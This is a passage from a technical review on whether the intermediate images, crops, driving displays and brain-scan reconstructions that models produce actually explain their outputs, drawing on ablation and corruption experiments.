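| Eight steps | 69.7 | 72.3 | 68.0 | 81.3 |
| Four steps | 57.8 | 71.5 | 66.0 | 81.3 |
| One step | 39.0 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 80.7 |
| Omission | 24.2 | 71.5 | 65.3 | 81.0 |
| Input copy | 27.3 | 71.0 | 64.7 | 82.3 |
| Gray canvas | 23.5 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 79.3 |
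| Raw noise | 20.3 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 73.0 |

Omitting the image cut accuracy on VSP from 72.2 to 24.2 per cent. It changed accuracy by no more than 2.0 points on VisPuzzle, BLINK-Jigsaw, MMVP and ChartQA. On VStar, it raised accuracy from 58.1 to 64.9 per cent. Lu and colleagues call the images *causal* on VSP, *harmful* on VStar and *decorative* on the other four benchmarks.

On VSP, ThinkMorph might do badly without an image simply because it was trained to have one at this point. The gray canvas and the input copy mostly rule out this explanation. Both supply an image without a route, and accuracy was about as low as with no image.

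ThinkMorph did about as well with an eight-step image as with a full one. With one or two steps, according to Lu and colleagues, the image is a noisy copy of the map without a legible path. Yet accuracy with the one-step image was 39.0 per cent, compared with 27.3 per cent for a clean copy of the map. The noisy version may contain hints of a route that the model can use but people can't see. If so, looking at a drawing may not reveal everything the model gets from it, even on a task where the drawing matters.

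On three of the four benchmarks with decorative images (VisPuzzle, BLINK-Jigsaw and MMVP), ThinkMorph gave the same answer with and without its image 95 to 97 per cent of the time, about as often as it did with two images drawn from different noise. Accuracy therefore stayed level because the image changed the answer on few questions, rather than because it helped on many and hurt on as many others. The result is less clear on ChartQA, where the answers matched only 78.6 per cent of the time. Lu and colleagues attribute this to chance variation in the text, since runs without an image matched one another only 86 per cent of the time.

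The drawing made so little difference partly because the text before it already gave an answer on 41 per cent of the BLINK-Jigsaw questions and 28 per cent of the MMVP questions. ThinkMorph kept that answer 98 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only the drawing and the final answer could easily assume that the drawing led to the answer.

On VStar, the drawings did affect the answers, but made them worse, by 2.0 to 11.6 points (95 per cent confidence interval). An image can therefore affect an answer and still be a bad reason for it. ThinkMorph did better still, at 71.7 per cent, when it answered immediately, without reasoning in text or images.

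Bagel-Zebra-CoT, built from the same base model as ThinkMorph, showed the reverse pattern on the same benchmark. It got 52.9 per cent of the VStar questions right with its drawings and 40.3 per cent without them. We can therefore learn little about drawings in general from testing one model on one task. Answering directly was the most accurate option in nine of 14 model-benchmark pairings.

### Why corruption is a weaker test than omission

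In Lu and colleagues' tests on MMVP, ThinkMorph did not rely on its drawings. Its accuracy was 81.3 per cent with them and 81.0 per cent without them. Replacing the drawings with raw noise lowered accuracy by 8.3 points, to 73.0 per cent, so if the researchers had tested only with noise, they could easily have concluded that the model relied on its drawings.

The noise did damage of its own. Let F be the accuracy with the full image, O the accuracy with no image and C the accuracy with a corrupted image. Then

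F − C = (F − O) + (O − C).

The first bracket is the drawing's contribution, and the second is the harm from putting something bad in its place. On MMVP, the 8.3-point drop divides into 0.3 and 8.0, so nearly all of it came from the noise. On VSP, the 51.9-point drop divides into 48.0 and 3.9, so nearly all of it came from losing the drawing. A corruption test measures only the total drop, which shows that the model's answers depend on whatever is in the image's place, but not that the model benefits from its own drawings.

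Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *See2Think*, found a similar gap in larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In their experiment, a model reasoned in text and wrote instructions for changing a picture, such as highlighting an object or adding a line. A separate program made each change and returned the new picture. In one condition the program returned a natural-looking but wrong picture, and in another the model planned its changes but received no picture.

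On two types of question about three-dimensional scenes, the four models averaged 63.6 per cent correct with the ordinary pictures, 50.0 per cent with the wrong ones, and 64.9 per cent when they got no picture back. The wrong pictures lowered accuracy a lot, even though the ordinary ones hadn't raised it. Yan and colleagues therefore distinguish a picture's usefulness from a model's dependence on it. Their comparison is less controlled than the ThinkMorph one, because the models wrote new text in each condition.

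### Puzzles with drawn answers

In *VBVR-Pro*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that drawings mattered much more than the text between them. They trained the model SenseNova-U1 on 1.25 million puzzles, with solutions that alternated text and images. The final answer was also an image, and a program for each type of puzzle scored it from 0 to 1. At test time, the researchers changed either the intermediate text or the intermediate images before the model continued.

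| Change to the intermediate steps | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.638 |
| Text removed | 0.533 |
| Text contradicted, for example "left" changed to "right" | 0.530 |
| Image removed | 0.099 |
| Image covered in strong noise | 0.190 |

The noise result alone would have been hard to interpret, for the reason MMVP illustrates. Removal is the better test, and here it did even more harm than noise. If the model had been following its written directions, false ones should have lowered its score more than missing ones, but the two scores are almost the same.

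Still, the drop from 0.638 to 0.099 exaggerates how much the intermediate images help. Xu and colleagues trained another version of the model with the same text but only one image per solution, and it scored 0.527. Training without the extra images therefore lowered the score by only 0.111, while removing them from a model trained with them lowered it by 0.539. When the researchers instead removed the picture of the puzzle, the original model scored 0.064. It did hardly better without its intermediate images than without the puzzle, which looks more like a breakdown than the loss of an aid to reasoning.

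One possible explanation is that the model learned to make each image by editing the previous one. An intermediate image would then supply the background and objects as well as the latest step of the solution. Lu and colleagues' input-copy test would help check this. If a copy of the original puzzle restored most of the score, the model had mainly lacked an image to edit.

The comparison between images and text holds despite this objection. Replacing the text with meaningless placeholders during training lowered the score by only 0.009, and removing the text at test time lowered it by 0.105. Both losses are much smaller than the corresponding losses for images. But the gap depends on the model. When Xu and colleagues trained ThinkMorph on the same puzzles, using several images instead of one raised its score by only 0.024, and meaningful text made no difference.

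Training can also determine whether a model uses its drawings. *How and What to Imagine?* (2026) compares two models that draw an image before answering questions about a scene seen from several viewpoints. One was trained in the ordinary way. The other was trained with part of the original evidence hidden when it answered, so it had to get the missing information from its drawing. The researchers then tested both models by hiding each drawing before the model answered. They found that the ordinary model had largely ignored its drawings, while the other relied on them for questions that required visual reasoning.

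Better drawings alone may not fix the ordinary kind of model. *ThinkMorph-SSL* (2026) reports a test on 500 spatial questions in which researchers replaced the generated image with a verified correct one. The paper concludes that a model must learn to use what an image shows, as well as follow the format of alternating text and images.

### Replacing the crops

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran a corruption test on two models that request crops, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. They moved and resized each crop at random so that it showed the wrong part of the photograph. The overlap between the old and new rectangles had to be less than a tenth of the total area they covered. In a separate test, the researchers left the crops alone and had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the models' written reasoning.

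On VStar, the wrong crops lowered DeepEyes's accuracy by 1.05 points and Pixel-Reasoner's by 1.64, while the mistakes in the text lowered them by 13.09 and 8.20 points. Results were similar on HR-Bench, a set of questions about very large photographs. The wrong crops caused no statistically significant change in either model's accuracy.

For these questions, it made little difference on average whether the crops showed the right place. A corruption that does almost no harm is easier to interpret than one that does a lot, because there is little damage to explain. But the comparison with text is uneven, because a mistake inserted into the text states something false, while a wrong crop shows something irrelevant and the model can still see the whole photograph. When a model makes several crops, the text between them may also describe what an earlier crop showed. Liu and colleagues kept that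 text fixed, so their test would miss any influence the crop had through it. They call the experiment a diagnostic probe, not strict causal identification.

An omission test would compare the same model's reasoning with and without its zoom tool. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) sets up this comparison for six models by changing their instructions but not their weights.

Liu and colleagues also examined what the crops contained. GPT-4o judged whether they supported the model's answer, and then tried to answer the question from the crops alone. Pixel-Reasoner's crops supported its answer on 26.2 per cent of the VStar questions, and GPT-4o could answer correctly from them on 41.0 per cent. The researchers blame the training of these models, which rewarded them for making crops whether or not the crops showed anything useful. They trained a new model with the reward

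R = R(accuracy) + R(format) + α·S·M,

where α is a fixed weight and S is 1 if another model can answer correctly from the crops alone and 0 otherwise. M is larger when the crops are smaller. Without M, the model could get the reward by cropping almost the whole photograph.

The new model's crops were enough for a correct answer on 75.9 per cent of the VStar questions. Replacing them with wrong ones lowered its accuracy by 3.66 points, a statistically significant drop, while mistakes in the text lowered it by 17.80. The crops had become much better evidence for checking the answer, but they still had a fairly small influence on it. They may therefore be enough to verify a claim about a photograph, but they aren't enough to explain why the model made it.

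### Checking each statement about a picture

Many models reason about a picture only in text, without drawing or cropping anything. For these models, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, check each statement about the picture separately. Their judge is another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and it works as follows:

1. Describe the picture in detail, to have something to compare the statements with.
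2. Split the written reasoning into steps.
3. Label each step as perception, if it refers to what is in the picture, or as reasoning, if it only draws a conclusion.
4. Decide whether each perception step is true of the picture.

The *unfaithful perception rate* is the share of perception steps that are false. If a model makes ten statements about a street scene and one of them mentions a dog that isn't there, the rate is 10 per cent.

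Two people labelled the reasoning for 300 questions to test the judge. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its agreement with them was 0.93 for telling perception from reasoning but only 0.69 for telling true statements from false ones, which matters more.

Uppaal and colleagues call written reasoning "faithful" if it describes the picture accurately, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. They acknowledge the difference with a diagram in which the answer comes directly from the model's internal state, bypassing the written reasoning.

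They also tried correcting the false statements. A second model looks for the first false step, and the original model rewrites it, within a limited number of attempts, before continuing. On MMVP, ThinkLite-VL started with a false-statement rate of 8.4 per cent and an accuracy of 35.0 per cent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet finding the errors, the rate fell to 1.7 per cent and accuracy rose to 39.7 per cent. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the rate fell to 2.1 per cent, but accuracy also fell, to 32.0 per cent.

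So removing false statements doesn't reliably produce right answers. But MMVP has only 300 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The 1.7 per cent may also be too low, because the model that found the errors and the model that judged the result are both versions of Claude and may overlook the same mistakes.

### What dependence on an image establishes

ThinkMorph's results on VSP are the best evidence here that a model uses its own drawings. The model's accuracy falls when the drawing is omitted or replaced with a gray canvas or a copy of the input, and it recovers as the drawn route becomes clearer. In most cases, then, the drawing a person sees helped to produce the answer. But accuracy is an average, and ThinkMorph still solved about a quarter of the puzzles with no image, so the drawing may not have mattered for a particular puzzle.

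Even when a model uses its drawing, the drawing may not be the whole reason for the answer. ThinkMorph also has the original map and its own text. More importantly, it has to settle on a route while it turns noise into an image, and the written answer may just repeat that route. In that case the drawing shows where the answer came from but not why the model chose that route over another, because it is an intermediate result that leaves out any search behind it.

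The omission test also doesn't show that the answer agrees with the drawing. Lu and colleagues took ThinkMorph's routes from its written answers, not its pictures. A drawing could help for reasons unrelated to the route a viewer sees in it. In Valmeekam and colleagues' experiment, for example, shuffled search records improved a model's paths without matching them. A program like the ones that check maze videos could extract the drawn route and compare it with the written one.

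Replacing the drawing with a different but equally good one would be a stronger test. The 5 by 5 maze in the section on still images has two shortest routes, one along the top and right edges and the other along the left and bottom. Suppose a model draws the first route, then writes "right" four times and "down" four times. Researchers could swap in a drawing of the second route and change nothing else. If the model reads its answer from the picture, it should now write "down" four times and then "right" four times. If it still gives the original answer, the route in the picture didn't determine that answer.

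Xu and colleagues write that replacing an intermediate image can redirect their model's final answer. This would be good evidence that the model uses the image, but their table of scores covers only removal and noise. A third drawing, with a route through a wall, would test whether the model compares the picture with the maze. A model that copied the illegal route would be relying fully on its drawing, and its answer would be wrong as a result.

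## Driving systems that display what they detect

Demonstrations of self-driving cars often include a computer-drawn view of the road, with boxes around other vehicles and a line for the car's intended path. This display can explain the car's behavior, such as braking for a cyclist, only if the *planner*, the part of the system that chooses the path, uses the detections on the screen. Researchers needed experiments to find out whether ThinkMorph used its drawings. In a driving system, the design answers part of this question without experiments, because some planners receive the displayed data and others don't.

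The displays usually contain some of these elements:

- *Object boxes* mark vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, often with lines for their predicted movements.
- *Lane maps* show lane markings and the edges of the road.
- An *occupancy grid* divides the ground into small cells and gives the probability that something will be in each cell at a given moment.
- A *cost map* gives each cell a number for how bad it would be for the car to be there at a given moment.
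- The *planned path* shows where the car intends to be over the next few seconds.

The planned path is the planner's output, so it shows the car's planned movement but not the reason for it. Any of the other displayed items could be part of the reason, depending on how the system is built.

### The planner of 2019

Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, describe a system that researchers at Uber and the University of Toronto first presented in 2019. It takes ten successive laser scans of the surroundings and a detailed road map. A shared network turns these into an internal state, and two separate branches read that state. One branch draws boxes around vehicles and predicts their movements, while the other produces a series of cost maps for the next three seconds. The system then generates many paths that a car could physically drive and picks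 the cheapest:

s* = argminₛ Σₜ cₜ(sₜ),

where sₜ is the car's position on path s at time t, and cₜ(sₜ) is the cost of being there. For example, if staying in lane costs 2, 3 and 9 at three successive moments and moving left costs 2, 4 and 4, the car moves left, because 10 is less than 14.

The path depends only on the cost maps and the list of candidate paths, so the cost maps accurately show which places the planner avoided, but not why. Training only pushed the network to give a human driver's path a lower cost than randomly generated alternatives, and it supplied no correct costs to match. The 9 in the example could come from a parked van, a solid line on the road or an accidental pattern in the training data.

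The system never uses the boxes to choose a path, although they seem to supply the missing reason. Zeng and colleagues present them as part of what makes the system interpretable and report how accurately they match the real vehicles. That accuracy can't show whether the planner relied on the same information.

Zeng and colleagues also trained a version without box labels, which could not display boxes. It avoided other vehicles about as well as an otherwise identical version that learned to draw them, with 1.42 per cent of its planned paths running into another vehicle within three seconds, compared with 1.40 per cent. Learning to draw boxes did reduce lane violations, from 3.85 to 3.26 per cent.

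### Required steps and side outputs

A year later, some of the same researchers pointed out in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) that this design's planner "might ignore detections or motion forecasts". In the 2020 system, the planner gets its information about other road users from the occupancy grids that people can see.

Suppose there is a cyclist ahead. When the display is a *required step*, the system works like this:

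1. The network turns the sensor data into an occupancy grid, with high probabilities in the cells around the cyclist.
2. The system sends this grid to the screen and to the planner.
3. The planner adds a cost to every candidate path that enters those cells.
4. It chooses the cheapest path, which goes around the cyclist.

When the display is a *side output*, the steps are different:

1. The network turns the sensor data into an internal state.
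2. One branch reads the internal state and draws a box around the cyclist.
3. Another branch reads the same internal state and produces a path.
4. The screen shows the box and the path together.

If the grid is a required step, engineers can delete the cyclist from it, run the planner again and see whether the path changes. Deleting a box that is only a side output changes the picture but not the path. The car may well have steered around the cyclist because of information in the shared internal state, but it may instead have copied the movement of the car in front, and the screen would look the same either way.

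A required step also lets engineers break a decision down into parts. For the objects around the car, Sadat and colleagues' planner calculates

cost = Σₜ Σ꜀ [w꜀·o꜀(t) + u꜀·o꜀(t, λ)·v(t)].

Here o꜀(t) is the highest probability of finding an object of class c, such as a cyclist, in any cell that the car would cover at time t. o꜀(t, λ) is the same probability with a safety margin λ around the car, v(t) is the car's speed, and w꜀ and u꜀ are learned weights. The second term raises the path's cost when the car drives fast near something that might be an obstacle. If the weight w for cyclists is 100 and the probability is 0.3, the first term adds 30 to the path's cost at time t.

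The planner also penalizes running red lights, crossing lane boundaries, braking sharply and leaving the route. So one of these penalties may make the car brake even when the grid is empty. Decisions about other road users must go through the grid, but it doesn't contain everything the planner uses.

Over five seconds, 1.78 per cent of the new system's planned paths led to a collision, compared with 5.22 per cent for the 2019 design on the same data. This result shows that a planner can be restricted in this way and still perform well. It doesn't prove that the required step made the system safer, because Sadat and colleagues mention other possible causes, such as checking the whole area the car covers instead of only its centre.

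### Hidden information

A required step explains a decision only if the displayed numbers match their labels. Sadat and colleagues trained the whole system together, so planning errors also adjusted the network that produces the occupancy grid. Suppose human drivers in the training data slow down beside bus stops. The network could learn to assign a 3 per cent probability of a pedestrian to the empty cells there, because this makes the planner slow down too. A viewer would probably not notice such a faint value, but the decision would depend on it. The system is also trained to predict occupancy accurately, which discourages this but doesn't rule it out. A simple test would be to replace every value too faint to see with zero and check whether the path changes.

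More information can leak when a planner receives learned features, which are internal numbers with no fixed label. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined versions of two well-known systems, UniAD and VAD, whose planners received no direct reading of the car's speed. An earlier module, which turned the camera images into features laid out as a view from above, still used the car's own motion. Removing that input raised the average error in the planned path from 0.66 to 1.03 metres for UniAD and from 0.72 to 1.25 metres for VAD. The planners had apparently been getting information about the car's motion from features meant to describe its surroundings.

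A recent system called CW-Net displays concepts such as "Close to Cyclist" to explain a car's driving decisions. The self-driving company Motional calls these explanations "causally faithful" because, it says, the part of the system that makes the final decision acts only on these concepts. The display may correctly show which concept made the car brake, but "Close to Cyclist" is a name for a score that a network has learned to compute, and that score might also rise in a narrow street with no cyclist. The display would then be wrong about what was on the road, even though the score it showed did cause the braking.

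### Tesla's account of its network

Tesla's description of its displays has changed over the years. In 2022, Teslarati, a news site that covers the company, reported a post by Ashok Elluswamy, then Tesla's director of Autopilot software. He wrote that Tesla was using occupancy networks to enable "sophisticated collision avoidance", so the predicted occupancy helped determine how the car drove at the time.

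Elluswamy (2025), then head of Tesla's AI team, gave a talk at a workshop of the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV). *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* describes a single network that takes in video and other data and produces the next steering and acceleration commands. Elluswamy says the network no longer detects vehicles and road boundaries as an explicit step. Engineers can still prompt it to predict objects, traffic lights, road boundaries and 3D occupancy, or to explain a decision in words. He adds that "the only thing that actually matters in the car is the control actions", and calls everything else "auxiliary", though helpful for predicting the right actions.

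So by Elluswamy's account, these predictions are side outputs. Written reasoning is a partial exception. He says the network can produce reasoning before it acts when a situation calls for it, or act directly when it doesn't. When it reasons first, the action could depend on what it has written, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

He repeated much of this in a post on X. In its section on interpretability, as translated in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), he argues that end-to-end networks are not too hard to debug because they can also produce intermediate results that people understand. One is a 3D model of the scene, made of many small, soft-edged blobs of colour and built from the car's cameras in about 220 milliseconds. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* also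 presents this model as a tool for making the network interpretable.

In June 2026, Elluswamy made a somewhat stronger claim in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026), comparing the extra outputs to "reasoning traces that help produce the correct action". He says that if the car does the wrong thing, engineers can trace the error to what the system failed to understand. He gives examples but no experiment in which changing one of these outputs changed the car's action.

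This claim is also in tension with Elluswamy's case for using a single network. He argues that a fixed interface between perception and planning loses information. In his example, Tesla's car waited for some chickens that were crossing the road, but backed up and drove around some geese that were standing still. He says a bird's intentions would be very hard to write down in a form that one module could pass to another. If he is right, a display of boxes labelled "bird" would also leave out the information that led the car to treat the chickens and geese differently. Such a display can explain less of a system's behaviour as the system gains more from information that doesn't fit into the display.

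A driving system can be called "end-to-end" whether or not the output it displays is a required step in deciding how to drive. The term usually means that developers train the whole system together, from sensors to driving. Sadat and colleagues trained a system this way with an occupancy grid as an intermediate step. By contrast, Waymo's research model EMMA produces paths, objects and road maps as separate outputs of one network, according to a paper quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

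### Planning without the cameras

Li and colleagues' study is the best-known demonstration that a driving system's plan can be independent of what it displays. The study covers systems from 2023 and a test called nuScenes, which uses recordings of human driving. The system receives a recorded scene and plans a path for the next three seconds, and researchers measure how far that path is from the one the human took. This is an *open-loop* test, because the planned path never affects what happens next.

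The car was driving straight ahead in 73.9 per cent of the recordings. The researchers trained a small network, Ego-MLP, without camera images, using only the car's speed, acceleration and turning angle, along with a command such as "turn left". Its average error was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 0.46 for UniAD when their planners also received this information. A rule that always continued straight at the current speed had an error of only 0.83 metres.

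Li and colleagues then changed VAD's inputs one at a time. The detection score in the table measures how well VAD detected objects, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Change to VAD's inputs | Detection score | Average path error (metres) | Collisions (%) | Paths that hit the kerb (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| Blank camera images | 0.0 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| Speed reading halved | 45.5 | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 |

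When given blank images, VAD detected nothing, but its planned paths moved only 9 centimetres further from the human driver's on average. When given half the true speed, it detected objects as well as before, but its paths were wrong by more than 3 metres. Someone watching the object display would have expected the blank images to affect the paths more than the wrong speed did.

Part of this result is reasonable. Where a car will be in three seconds depends on its speed, so even a good planner would make mistakes with a false speed reading. The small effect of the blank images is more worrying, although the average error understates that effect. Collisions rose by almost two-thirds, so the cameras must have mattered in some scenes. Those scenes have little effect on the average because the test consists mostly of driving straight.

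A *closed-loop* test is more demanding, because the car carries out its plan, receives new sensor data and plans again. A small mistake can put it in a position that no human driver reached in the recordings. Sadat and colleagues ran such a test in 2020, in 80 simulated scenes where other vehicles emerged from hidden positions and did not give way. Their system crashed in 9.8 per cent of runs, compared with 18.5 per cent for a version that predicted each vehicle's path instead of an occupancy grid. Both planners used the displayed predictions, so the difference shows that the choice of representation matters even when the planner is required to use one.

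Elluswamy warned in 2025 that excellent open-loop results may not carry over to real driving. Tesla now tests its driving network in a closed loop, where a second network generates video for all eight cameras in response to the car's actions. In one example, engineers replayed a scene where an older version had passed too close to a pedestrian, and the newer version moved aside much earlier. Such replays test how well the car drives. To test the display, engineers would also have to record whether the display showed the pedestrian in the original scene, and whether it improved along with the driving.

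### Editing the scene

Some driving systems produce explanations in words. *Hint-AD*, a system from 2024, ties its descriptions to the driving network's intermediate outputs, because earlier explanations often had no connection to them. This makes the words agree with the outputs on display, but they explain the driving only if the planner also uses those outputs.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether stated reasons and driving change together. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes some reasoning and then produces an action, in this case a series of points for the car to follow. In a small initial study, an annotator compared the reasoning that Alpamayo, an open driving model, wrote for 200 scenes before and after a round of reinforcement learning. After the training, the model often planned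 better paths even when its reasoning had not changed or had become worse.

Foutter and colleagues then trained their own model to describe the scene, justify a move, name the manoeuvre and produce the path, in that order. By their strictest definition, the model's reasoning is faithful only if the path depends on it at every stage. For example, replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" in the reasoning text should make the car turn right, whatever the cameras show.

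Because that is impractical to train for directly, they used a weaker standard. A second model checks five links in the chain, such as whether the description fits the images and whether the path fits the named manoeuvre. If R is 1 for a consistent link and 0 for an inconsistent one, the whole chain gets

F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅,

so one broken link brings the score to zero. The researchers trained the model with a reward based on these checks. On new scenes from Germany, 61.4 per cent of its chains were fully consistent, compared with 43.4 per cent for a model trained only to match human paths. Its average path error was about 4 per cent higher. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could be consistent throughout and still choose its path by some other route.

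The researchers also tested this by having Gemini 3.1 Pro paint a hazard into 66 of the German scenes, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle coming the wrong way or a falling cyclist. Each hazard was meant to require a change in both the reasoning and the path. The edited scenes had no correct path to compare with, so Gemini also judged the responses. The table gives the percentage of scenes with a suitable response.

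| Model | Reasoning responded | Path responded | Both, with the right reason for the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for consistency | 18.2 | 31.8 | 7.6 |
| Trained to match expert reasoning | 9.1 | 21.2 | 4.5 |
| Trained only to match human paths | 16.7 | 24.2 | 4.5 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 4.6 |

In one scene with an added cyclist, the model trained only on paths wrote that it should slow down but then planned to speed up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield, but it steered without braking.

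Foutter and colleagues report that their consistency-trained model responded 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo by the strictest measure. Their model responded in five scenes out of 66 and Alpamayo in three out of 65, a difference that could easily be chance. There is also little sign that the consistency-trained model's reasoning and path moved together. Its reasoning responded in 12 scenes and its path in 21. If the two were unrelated, we would expect both to respond in about four scenes, and the judge found a matching response in five. The comparison is rough because the judge also required the right reason for the action.

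The test has other weaknesses. None of the models was trained on AI-generated images, so they may have missed some hazards because the pictures looked odd. Gemini both added the hazards to the images and graded the answers, and it may have detected its own additions more easily than a person would. The researchers treat the scores as a rough guide to robustness, not as a measure of driving ability. A control with harmless edits, such as an extra tree far from the road, would also help, since these edits should change neither the reasoning nor the path.

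Even a perfect score would not show that a model's stated reasons caused its decisions. If a painted fire makes a model write "fire ahead" and brake, the words may have caused the braking, or the model may have produced both from the same internal state. To tell which, researchers would have to edit the words while keeping the scene the same. Failures are easier to interpret, because if the path changes and the stated reasons don't, the reasons have left out something that affected the decision.

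### Side outputs for finding faults

Developers can reply that a display can be useful without explaining a decision. In his 2026 talk, Elluswamy gives the example of a car that parks too close to a white car. Engineers can check the 3D reconstruction to see whether the network got the white car's shape or position wrong and, if so, correct the problem in training.

This is a reasonable way to look for faults if engineers treat what they find as a lead. If the white car is missing from the reconstruction, the network probably failed to perceive it, because the display and the driving commands draw on the same internal state. But the fault could also lie in the branch that draws the reconstruction. If the white car is in the right place, the network had the information somewhere, but the driving commands may not have used it. VAD shows how badly such reasoning can fail, since its object display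 could be empty while its path hardly changed. Engineers could find out how far to trust a display by comparing how often it is wrong just before a driving error with how often it is wrong in ordinary driving. If there is no difference, the display does not help them find the faults behind those errors.

Some evidence supports Elluswamy's other claim, that learning to predict these things helps a network drive. When Li and colleagues added a map-drawing task to a simple planner, the share of paths that hit the kerb fell from 4.26 to 2.60 per cent. On turns, the collision rate fell from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent. But when the car was going straight, the collision rate rose from 0.40 to 0.91 per cent, and the average path error rose from 0.48 to 0.97 metres. Training a network to produce a side output can therefore improve its driving in some situations and worsen it in others, but neither effect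 shows that the planner uses the map on the screen.

Elluswamy also said in 2025 that the extra outputs give "some guarantees" of safety. That claim is too strong for a side output, because a correct picture of a pedestrian doesn't guarantee that the car will stop. However, a separate safety program could compare the planned path with the displayed objects and reject any path that runs into one. The display would have to be accurate, but it wouldn't have to show how the planner made its choice.

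After planning a path, UniAD adjusts it to stay away from cells that its occupancy grid marks as occupied. Li and colleagues found that this adjustment reduced collisions with other road users from 0.62 to 0.51 per cent. It also increased the share of paths that hit the kerb from 1.72 to 7.83 per cent, because it ignored where the road ended.

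## Images reconstructed from brain activity

In brain-decoding research, a person looks at a photograph in a scanner, and a neural network turns the recorded brain activity into an image meant to resemble that photograph. Like a picture of a network's internal state, this image depends partly on the decoder that draws it. But researchers know which photograph the person saw, and they have developed unusually good methods for checking how much of the image comes from the brain. The same methods would suit the decoders that developers attach to robot world models.

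In *High-resolution image reconstruction with latent diffusion models from human brain activity*, Takagi and Nishimoto present reconstruction as a way to understand how the brain represents the world. A reconstructed image can help with this only if its content comes from the brain activity and not from the generator's prior.

### From a scan to a picture

Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa (2025), in *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation*, trace the field from early programs that sorted brain activity into categories to today's detailed images. Recent methods mostly work like this:

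1. *Record.* A person views thousands of photographs while a scanner measures activity in small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels.
2. *Describe the photographs.* A network turns each photograph, or captions that people wrote for it, into a list of numbers called features.
3. *Train a translator.* A regression learns to predict the features from the voxel activity.
4. *Translate.* When the person views a new photograph, the translator predicts its features from brain activity alone.
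5. *Generate.* An image generator turns the predicted features into a picture.

The generator receives information about the new photograph only through the predicted features. If those features encode little more than "giraffe", a good generator will still produce a sharp giraffe in a plausible landscape.

### Familiar scenes and new ones

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, re-examined two methods that use text-guided image generators, Takagi and Nishimoto's StableDiffusionReconstruction and Ozcelik and VanRullen's Brain-Diffuser. Both draw a rough image from predicted image features, then use a diffusion model to redraw it to fit predicted CLIP features. The researchers compared them with iCNN, an older method from their own laboratory. iCNN adjusts an image until its features in an object-recognition network match the predicted ones.

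Both text-guided methods had originally been tested on the Natural Scene Dataset (NSD), which has up to 30,000 brain recordings for each of eight people. On one person's NSD data, Brain-Diffuser captured the layout and subject of most test photographs, and StableDiffusionReconstruction captured the subject. Shirakawa and colleagues then tried Deeprecon, a data set from their laboratory whose test photographs come from categories absent from the training set. It also includes artificial images, such as simple geometric shapes. iCNN worked on both data sets. On Deeprecon, the text-guided methods still produced realistic pictures, even for the shapes, but the pictures looked much less like what the person had seen.

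A further experiment on NSD makes it unlikely that the text-guided methods failed on Deeprecon only because it has too little data, about 8,000 recordings per person. The researchers plotted the caption features of NSD's photographs and found about 40 clusters, most of which a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis" could describe. The test photographs fell largely into the same clusters as the training photographs. For each cluster, the researchers trained one translator without any photographs from it and compared it with another trained on equally many photographs that could include the cluster.

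They then checked which cluster each predicted set of features was closest to. Leaving a cluster out greatly reduced accuracy, often to zero, which is below the 2.5 per cent expected from random guessing. The translator was apparently assigning unfamiliar photographs to familiar categories.

In a stricter test, predicted features passed only if they were closer to the features of the correct photograph than to those of any of 8,859 training photographs. This is difficult because some training photographs closely resemble the test ones. Brain-Diffuser's CLIP features almost never passed, but some of the features that iCNN uses passed moderately often, so the recordings must contain more detail than the predicted CLIP features preserved.

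### Why predictions cluster

The translators in these methods are linear regressions, and their predictions have a simple form. If yᵢ is the list of features for the i-th training photograph, the prediction for a new one is

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N,

where the brain activity determines the weights m. Every prediction is therefore a mixture of the training photographs' features. If those features fall into a few clusters, the predictions tend to stay near them, which Shirakawa and colleagues call *output dimension collapse*.

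In *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) add that the formula itself restricts predictions only when there are fewer training photographs than features. With more photographs, predictions are limited because regression shrinks them towards the main directions in which the training features vary.

A translator can go well beyond its training examples if they are varied enough. In an early experiment, Miyawaki and colleagues trained separate predictors for different parts of a 10 by 10 grid of black and white squares. After training on 400 random patterns out of 2¹⁰⁰ possible ones, their system could reconstruct crosses and letters that were not in its training data. In simulations by Shirakawa and colleagues, training a translator on more clusters, with the same total amount of data, also let it recognize new clusters.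 The number of training clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions. More photographs of giraffes would therefore help much less than photographs of other things.

### Convincing pictures from scrambled data

For each test photograph, Takagi and Nishimoto generated five images and showed the most similar one in their paper. Shirakawa and colleagues tested this procedure on scrambled brain data. They shuffled each voxel's readings separately among the test photographs, which destroyed the link between the readings and what the person had seen. They then used the trained translators and the generator to make five images for each photograph and kept the most similar one. Some of these images convincingly resembled the photographs.

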